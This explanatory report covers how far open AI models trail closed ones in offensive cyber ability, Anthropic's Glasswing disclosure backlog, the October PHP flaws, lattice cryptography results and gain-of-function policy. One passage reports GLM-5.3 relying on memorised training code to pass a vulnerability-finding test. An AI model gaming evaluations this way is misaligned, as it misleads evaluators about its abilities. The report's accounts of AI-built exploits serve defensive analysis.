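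*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a closed model released in February.

Epoch AI measures general ability instead, by combining scores from many tests into one index. For each day from January to May 2026, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months. It rises to six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, rather than just not significantly lower. Epoch later did a similar comparison for cybersecurity, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

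| Who measured | Period or date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| UK AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. It appears to be in UK AISI's figures, but Epoch found that the general gap grew slightly, and its October figure for cybersecurity is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, so a difference of a month or two may not mean much.

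The true gap in ability may be wider than Epoch's general figure. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. The leading companies also don't always release their best models. But UK AISI thinks its results slightly understate what open models can do, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

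The gap also measures a head start over people who depend on open models, such as most criminals, but not over a hostile state, which may have a better model that it hasn't published. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "arrogant and foolish" for Americans to assume that they had the best models (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

### What a simulated network shows

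In November 2026 the testing company Vals compared models on two simulated company networks. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reported the results, citing WIRED. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved partners can use. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model.

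The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where a model had to break into one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%). The overall figures are averages over the two tests, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. If the two tests count equally, DeepSeek must have scored about 78% in the easier scenario and OpenAI's model about 75%, so the open model had caught up only in the easier scenario. Two scenarios are too few to say much about other networks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is newer than the model Vals tested.

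UK AISI's best-known simulated cyberattack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

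A model that finishes such a test can plan, recover from mistakes and carry out many dependent steps in the right order. The test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run bank's network, because nobody is defending the simulated network, actions that would set off an alarm have no consequences, and the designers have made sure that a route to the target exists.

An unreliable model may still be good enough for a criminal. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, someone who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts would cost $20 to $30 at DeepSeek's prices. Repeated failures on a real network might alert the defenders, but the attacker could instead try once at each of ten companies.

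Scores for a model tested by itself can also be misleading, because its performance depends heavily on the software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 fifteenth out of 18 models, 67 points behind the leader. When the firm added a *harness*, software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen has not tested open models with a harness as good. If those models improve as much, attackers who can write such software are less far behind than the measured gap suggests.

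### Finding a flaw and using it

Open models caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A model can find a flaw by noticing a mistake in the code, but to exploit it, the model has to make the program reach that mistake, get past the protections around it, and take control of the program rather than just crash it.

The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user of a website open another user's records. On a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while the best result from Anthropic's Claude Code was 37%. Semgrep cautioned that this was one run on one kind of flaw. Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that detection "was never the party trick", and that no open model was close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack.

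Government tests supported his view. In ExploitBench, models receive 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, along with the patches, and try to build the most powerful exploit they can. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 and Mythos Preview at 57.2. Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let an attacker run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

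As long as open models can find flaws but not exploit them, defenders could benefit, because they can often repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Under those conditions, a volunteer with a cheap model gains more than a criminal does.

That stage may not last long. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. In October Epoch similarly used GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and it produced exploits that worked against six releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore end the defenders' head start on that flaw before most people can install it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports one security expert's view that the usual 90-day disclosure process no longer makes sense.

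Finding flaws in test programs is also easier if the model has seen the code before. The security company Irregular added flaws to open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for differences between the two versions, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was in the program all along. Closed models also use remembered code, so high scores are less impressive for both kinds of model, but this doesn't show whether open or closed models' scores are inflated more.

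### What people expected in spring 2026

After Mythos Preview appeared in April, several people estimated how long defenders had. In May Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks gave organisations a "narrow three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven exploits started becoming normal, according to R&D World. That window would close between August and October. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of UK AISI said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models. If that applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between September and November. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months.

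Other closed models arrived faster than that. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media. But OpenAI is only one company, and it also restricted its model's strongest cyber abilities, so most attackers gained little.

Open models took longer. In August Z.ai reported that in its own tests GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American models at finding known flaws but still trailed them at writing exploits. Irregular later had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 complex attacks, and it finished three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, although AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it still trailed the leaders. Epoch's gap of six to seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's announcement, would put the model level with the leaders of January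 or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If so, Lambert was wrong to say that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos, and defenders still had some of their head start in the autumn.

Strait's estimate has described the gap reasonably well, but nobody could safely have used it to predict when an open model would match Mythos. Epoch AI pointed out that Mythos and GPT-5.6 were so far above the earlier trend that past delays were weak evidence of how long rivals would need this time. UK AISI gave a similar warning about its own figures.

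Klarich's forecast is harder to judge because he predicted attacks rather than test scores. In August the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. One attack doesn't show that such attacks have become the norm, but it does show that at least one attacker didn't wait for an open model as good as Mythos.

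## Whether defenders used their head start: software flaws in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. Until then, only selected defenders would have access to Mythos Preview. Open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones, so this head start would last until about the autumn.

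### Who got the model

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). From August its business customers could have a newer model, Mythos 5, scan their code, but they received only the results, not direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

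Mythos Preview's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws before the announcement.

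Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Defenders can use the credits to find flaws and draft repairs, but somebody, often a volunteer in open-source software, still has to check each repair and take responsibility for it.

### From a suspicion to an installed patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a public dashboard, which make it possible to follow flaws from discovery to patch. A flaw starts as a *candidate*, meaning a crash or suspected weakness that a Claude model has found. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. The maintainers then have to understand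 the problem, write a patch and release it.

These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by that firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
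| Patched | 629 |

About three-quarters of the candidates had reached neither a security firm nor a maintainer. Even among the findings firms had confirmed, fewer than a third had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or had already been fixed, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that several maintainers were badly overstretched and that some had asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious Mythos finding at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that have been patched, so it doesn't show how long the others will wait.

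*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic made about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if they received no new reports.

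That is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic doesn't know about some patches because maintainers don't always announce them, and many of the reports were recent. Under the usual deadline of 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, a maintainer who got a report in October was not yet late. Still, Anthropic admitted in May that the low number of patches partly reflected a "genuine problem", and that its own reports were adding to the load.

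A patch protects nobody until people install it, and the dashboard has no figure for installations. When WannaCry hit hospitals in 2017, a patch had been available for two months.

The backlog also creates a risk, because Anthropic and its contractors now hold details of thousands of confirmed flaws that nobody has fixed. The flaws existed before Mythos found them, but an attacker would have had to find them one at a time, and a thief could now steal the whole list. Anthropic at first publishes only a *hash* of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint that does not reveal the flaw but lets people check later that Anthropic did not alter its account. Anthropic and its contractors still have to protect the files that contain the details.

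### 217 fixes or 629?

On 9 November Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It compares Anthropic's 37,966 findings with a public ledger in which Anthropic lists individual flaws. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 217 had the status "fixed". Garrity called this "a staggering failure".

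Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the remaining counts. Anthropic had reported 4,866 flaws not yet counted as fixed and had yet to report another 193. A further 1,654 were duplicates, and it had withdrawn 419. Adding the 217 fixes to the 4,866 gives 5,083 reports, close to the dashboard's 5,087, but the dashboard listed 629 patches rather than 217.

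| Fixes | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217, from the ledger | All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217, from the ledger | 5,083 reports to maintainers | 4.3% |
| 629, from the dashboard | All 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629, from the dashboard | 5,087 reports to maintainers | 12.4% |

Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so 12.4% is the fairest measure of how well they were keeping up. The shares of all candidates better show how far the whole effort had got, though some candidates will turn out to be harmless or already known.

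Anthropic does not explain why its two counts of fixes differ so much. The most likely reason is that a ledger entry changes to "fixed" only when the period of secrecy ends, some weeks after the patch. Garrity had other evidence that the ledger was incomplete. He had traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, to Anthropic's work, which was more than twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

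The ledger also gives a misleading picture of progress. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's September total as 421 fixes, and by that count maintainers had fixed 208 more by November. VulnCheck emphasizes that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes over those months. Both numbers are far below the nearly 12,000 findings Anthropic added in the same period.

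Garrity also reads the jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic's definitions don't support this. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own. If an outsider already knew about the flaw, Anthropic would withdraw the entry instead. Withdrawn entries rose by 174, but Anthropic can also withdraw an entry for other reasons. Outsiders probably did find some of these flaws, since Linux developers were seeing the same bug reported twice almost every day.

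Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic wants customers and governments to believe that its models are powerful and in responsible hands. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, which its customers would need less if an AI company fixed every flaw first. Their arithmetic is mostly sound, and they disagree because they used different denominators.

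### The fixes that nobody outside can count

Anthropic claimed that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, CNA reported, compared with 5,500 from its own scanning of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity.

The figures that VulnCheck used leave out the partners' private fixes, because the dashboard and ledger cover only the open-source programs that Anthropic scanned. A bank that repairs its payment system has no reason to tell the public. A cloud company can change the code on its own servers and protect every customer at once, often without requesting a CVE number. So the 217 fixes in the ledger can't disprove the 129,000, but outsiders can't check the 129,000 either. Also, a "verified" flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily repaired.

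The 129,000 figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That may be right, but the partners with the most to report may have been the most likely to respond.

There is better evidence that companies with their own engineers were fixing flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws in its October monthly release, more than in all of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026). Microsoft also had its own AI scanning system, so the fixes can't all be credited to Glasswing. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three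 weeks. Anthropic thought these customers were faster than open-source projects mainly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

The adaptation time depended heavily on who owned the software. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can tell an engineer to fix it the same afternoon. The same flaw in a library maintained by three volunteers might go unfixed for months, even if thousands of companies depend on it.

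Faster patching also makes more work for the people who install the patches. Infosecurity Magazine cites a security company's survey in which 22% of the heads of security at British organisations admitted to calling in sick or booking a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly release. The result is partly a joke about the industry, but somebody does have to test 1,411 patches before they go onto a hospital's computers.

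### What curl's maintainers found

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers can have a very different experience. On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. One of the projects was curl, a data-transfer program that runs on an enormous number of devices.

Curl received 45 reports, according to Poireault. VulnCheck looked at 34 of them. Curl's maintainers had judged 25 of those 34 and decided that six, about a quarter, were real vulnerabilities of low severity and that 19 were not vulnerabilities. They had yet to judge the other nine.

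The two rates measure different things. Anthropic's 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will never fix, perhaps because nobody could reach the faulty code in practice. It also covers only the findings sent to outside firms to check, whereas many of the reports that maintainers now get have had no such check. Curl is only one project, and an unusual one, because experts have searched it for years and have probably left few serious flaws to find. It can't show how well the scanner does in general. But volunteers still spend time rejecting reports, and the dashboard doesn't include that time.

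### Did access to the model make the difference?

To judge Glasswing, it would help to know how many flaws its partners would have found without it. In one comparison, 13 Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese firms, but only about 40% more when compared with 26 large firms from outside China.

The smaller figure deserves more weight. Chinese companies work under different disclosure rules, including a duty to report flaws to the government within two days, and most of the 267 are presumably much smaller than Microsoft or Google. Comparing the partners with more similar companies removes about two-thirds of the apparent effect.

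The remaining 40% may not all be due to Mythos either. Anthropic chose partners with critical software and the staff to secure it, and those companies had the most reason to search for more flaws in 2026 with or without Mythos. Some also had powerful AI models of their own. A fairer test would have been to pick half of a group of equally suitable applicants at random and give them access three months later than the rest, though it would have been hard to justify making a power company wait for an experiment.

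The measured difference could also be smaller than the real effect, because companies without Mythos could buy other good models and benefited when Glasswing partners fixed software that everyone uses. The comparison counts only disclosed flaws, so it would also miss any that a partner fixed on its own servers without disclosing them.

### Black October

By October, defenders had had a six-month head start. Five of the serious problems that gave "Black October" its name became public between 16 and 23 October. The worst was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language can be identified.

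According to Sundararajan in *Black October*, people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack might be possible, but nobody had made one work. Then two security companies, Calif and Google-owned Wiz, did it with AI. Calif was using OpenAI's models as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Both companies reported the flaws privately to the PHP Foundation.

In the days before the patch, the foundation told website owners that an emergency update was coming, details of the attack leaked, and OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP. The volunteers doing much of the repair work were now working in public. They released the patch on 21 October, but it did not cover older versions of PHP that many sites still used. The US National Security Agency told owners to install it at once or take their sites offline, and some governments took sites down, according to the Center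 for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, saw millions of attempted attacks.

Far fewer attacks succeeded. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports one confirmed campaign, in which attackers took over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Wiz had not seen a complete, successful attack among its own customers. The flaws are hard to exploit because the attack depends on how each server arranges its memory, so an exploit that works on one site usually fails on the next. When Hacktron, which sells AI security tools, tested AI models on this problem, the leading closed models adapted an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models failed. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. But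 if its test is right, the head start still helped defenders in October, because most criminals could not get the models that would have made the attack easy.

The other problems of that week turned out very differently.

| Problem | When the fix came | Known attacks by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | Widespread attempts, 24 firewalls taken over |
| Brotli, software for compressing web pages | 21 October | Listed by the US government as exploited, few details public |
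| Plex, a home media server | Early August | Attackers installed programs that mine cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, where companies store code | 21 October | None reported for the most severe flaw |
| Stolen or weak keys at eMudhra, which vouches for websites | Blocked on 17 October | None confirmed |

Plex's users had been able to install a fix for more than two months, which was enough of a head start. A better AI model for finding flaws would not have helped them.

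It is harder to decide whether the PHP episode counts for or against careful developers. Without AI, the flaws might have stayed hidden from both attackers and defenders for another twenty years. But two groups found them within a few months of each other, so a malicious group with similar tools could have done the same. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and does not know how the attacker learned the details. If the attacker found the flaws independently, the AI search came just in time, but if someone leaked them, the search made the attempt possible.

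OpenAI's programme did at least lead the team that developed fixes for the flaws it found, which is more useful to a small project than a report alone. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November, will presumably find more flaws like these, and PHP will need more people to fix them.

### How often attackers used the flaws

Companies and researchers published 5,045 software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's threat researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026.

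Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average still rose from about 11 to nearly 18. Most of the increase seems to have come from flaws that were already public, and the researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working attacks. An AI research agent found one flaw in a remote-support product, and attackers began using it within four days of its disclosure.

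Google also found that the flaws AI discovers tend to be more dangerous. About half of those it attributed to AI would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. The difference may only reflect which software people choose to scan with AI, since they are unlikely to spend money scanning unimportant software. The sample is also incomplete, because the public records have no standard way to mark a flaw as an AI discovery.

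VulnCheck argues from similar data that the danger of Mythos was exaggerated, because attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. That is 0.45%, slightly higher than Google's rate for all flaws, although the two companies keep different lists of attacks and two cases are too few to compare. The low number could mean that Glasswing worked, since it gives maintainers the chance to fix flaws before anyone hears about them, or that the flaws were never much use to attackers.

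Attackers also didn't need a new flaw to benefit from AI. In October Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, and Microsoft described another who was automating attacks on hundreds of organisations. Glasswing could not protect a company that had left an old flaw unpatched or used a weak password.

Anthropic has since decided to give maintainers less time. From January 2027 it plans to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline makes sense if other people will find the same flaws within weeks, as the Linux developers now assume. But if a volunteer maintainer is already months behind, attackers will read about the flaw before there is a patch.

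### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice-based cryptography*, describing a weakness that nobody can exploit. This kind of cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that should be too hard for even a quantum computer to solve. Large quantum computers do not exist yet, but they would break much of the encryption in use today, so governments and companies have begun moving to lattice-based replacements. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, became American standards in 2024.

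Unreleased Claude models found a quantum method that solves some of the underlying problems *asymptotically* faster than any known before. This means that it wins once the keys are large enough, although it may be slower at every size that anyone uses. Here it is far slower. The attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2 to the power of 1,000 basic units, a number with 302 digits, according to researchers who spoke to NPR for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The observable universe does not contain enough atoms to build one. (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR, but other reviewers reached the same conclusion.)

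Anthropic sent drafts of the results to independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing, much as a security researcher would handle a software flaw. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, some of whom had seen the work in advance, published its own assessment the same day. It advised everyone to keep adopting the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the older systems. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also expected others to improve the attack soon. The group asked for more standards based on different mathematics, so that one discovery could not undermine them all.

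This head start was about as good as they get. Replacing the encryption in banks and phones takes years, but the warning came while the attack was still far from practical and the move to the new systems had only begun. Defenders also learned what they could move to next, because the other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in a slower kind of lattice scheme that lacks the extra structure the new attack relies on.

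The publicity went less well. Some researchers had heard about the result around a workshop at MIT in mid-November. On Friday 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that on Sunday an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website without explaining the group's purpose. People began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and cryptocurrencies.

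Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, tried to calm them on Monday by writing that he did not think Bitcoin or Ethereum was affected. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that after the papers came out that night, he asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to "random folks like me" to reassure people. His complaint is fair, because Anthropic could have said on Sunday that current systems were safe without helping anyone break them. A company needs secrecy before publication when attackers could use what it has found, as they could with PHP, but nobody could have used the lattice attack.

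## When defensive research creates the danger: biology

Defensive research is riskier in biology than in cryptography, because virologists often need the live pathogen in the laboratory. If the lattice papers had leaked a month early, nobody could have used them to break into a bank. But a researcher who catches a pathogen without noticing can take it home, where it can multiply and spread to other people.

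Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than sending out a software update. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and vaccine makers worked faster than they ever had. Even so, the first large trials didn't produce results until November, and many people in poorer countries waited at least another year for a dose.

Work meant to protect people may have caused an epidemic. In 1977 an influenza strain from the 1950s reappeared and spread around the world. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* gives Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory accident as the likely cause.

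An epidemic like this counts towards *G* in the break-even condition, the harm that the careful developer causes. A company that looks for software flaws rarely does as much damage as a criminal who exploits them. But an escaped virus spreads in the same way whatever its makers intended, so one accident could do as much harm as the attack they were preparing to defend against.

### Two studies in ferrets

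The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier told a conference about his result before publishing it and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

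The researchers argued that the work would help prevent a pandemic. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread between mammals, and governments had more reason to prepare if it could. Surveillance teams that knew which genetic changes helped it spread could look for them in infected birds. Vaccine makers could choose better strains to prepare against, and test existing vaccines and drugs.

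Critics doubted most of this. Lipsitch and Galvani argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) that safer research could provide more useful knowledge. Surveillance teams test only a small fraction of the world's birds, and a mutation that is dangerous in one strain may do little in another. Public-health agencies look for known mutations when they assess a new strain, so knowing them has some use. But in 2026 Wain-Hobson was still asking, in *Headwinds and harm*, for one example of the riskier experiments leading to a test, drug or vaccine.

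The two teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. The board could only give advice. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the board first recommended publishing the papers without the details that could help someone misuse them. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still be able to get those details.

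In March 2012 the board changed its mind and voted to publish revised versions of both papers in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions had persuaded most members that the papers would not immediately enable an attack, and Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly in ferrets than early reports suggested. Members had also heard new evidence that the details would help surveillance, and officials had not found a practical way to give them only to people who needed them.

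The board had first proposed a form of managed access, but nobody had set up a system to run it. That left a choice in 2012 between telling everyone and telling almost no one, and the viruses already existed by then. The team that tested DNA-order screening in 2025, by contrast, had a nonprofit ready to vet each request for access.

### How likely is an escape?

In December 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the accident risk. American laboratories working at the second-highest level of containment had reported about two staff infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory work, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with an easily transmissible flu virus would spread around the world.

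Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. Because the pandemic could be enormous, they estimated that even this small chance means an average of between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how deadly the virus would be in people. At the same rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic.

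Fouchier replied in 2015 that these figures came from laboratories with different pathogens and weaker precautions. His staff worked in a specially designed facility, were vaccinated against H5N1, and would receive antiviral drugs and go into quarantine after an accident. He lowered the estimated risk for each precaution and calculated that the work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he lacked adequate data to support reductions that large.

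Fouchier was right that an average across many laboratories may not describe his. But his calculation holds only if the precautions work almost independently, and one mistake can defeat several at once. In 2014 American government scientists discovered that they had contaminated samples of a mild bird flu with the deadly H5N1 strain. Quarantine and antiviral drugs don't help someone who doesn't know they have handled a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* reports that in 2015 the United States found it had sent out live anthrax instead of inactivated anthrax in 575 shipments over a decade.

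If Fouchier's laboratory were ten times safer than the average, the estimate would fall to between 200 and 140,000 deaths a year. Better bird surveillance would still have to be very valuable to justify that risk. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, Lipsitch and his co-authors argued that researchers should count only the benefits they could not get from safer work. Supporters of the research, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, objected in a 2014 statement that its results are often unexpected, which makes risks and benefits hard to compare accurately. Most basic science also produces unexpected results, but this research, unlike most basic science, could start a pandemic.

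### Pauses and rules

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work on H5N1 for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year while governments prepared rules. In 2013 the US health department set conditions for funding, and the first was that the virus could arise through natural evolution.

Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle because it forbids scientists to build a pathogen they have only imagined. If nature would never produce the pathogen and no attacker is likely to, *p* is close to zero and there is almost nothing to defend against. Once built, it would threaten people only if it escaped from the laboratory or if someone stole or copied it.

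After the accidents of 2014, the government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The health department lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review system. The new system dropped the requirement that the pathogen be one that could evolve naturally, which allowed for the possibility that someone might engineer one. The pathogen still had to be a credible source of a future pandemic.

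Over the next seven years the department reviewed only four proposals. It approved two with changes, funded the safer parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might fall under the rules. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, or most of the research may have gone unreviewed.

The COVID-19 pandemic, which began in a city with a leading coronavirus laboratory, revived the dispute. Many virologists believe that the virus came from an animal market, but Epstein says there is no definitive evidence for either origin. Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, thought the pandemic supported some arguments on each side. It had shown how badly a new virus could hurt an unprepared world, which is a reason both to study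 such viruses and to avoid making them.

In 2024 the White House issued broader rules that were due to take effect on 6 May 2025 and left out the No Blue Sky principle. Researchers still had to show that the benefits justified the risks, but Epstein feared they could now claim vague future benefits for almost any experiment.

### The order of May 2025

The day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), says "dangerous gain-of-function research" could cause "widespread mortality". *Gain of function* means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, and the order targets changes that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Trump also told officials to suspend federal funding for such research and gave them 120 days to write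 the new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that is likely to make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the result could seriously harm society. If a project might produce such a result but isn't likely to, an independent panel has to review it first. The policy also bans bringing back extinct pathogens, and a footnote prohibits mirror organisms.

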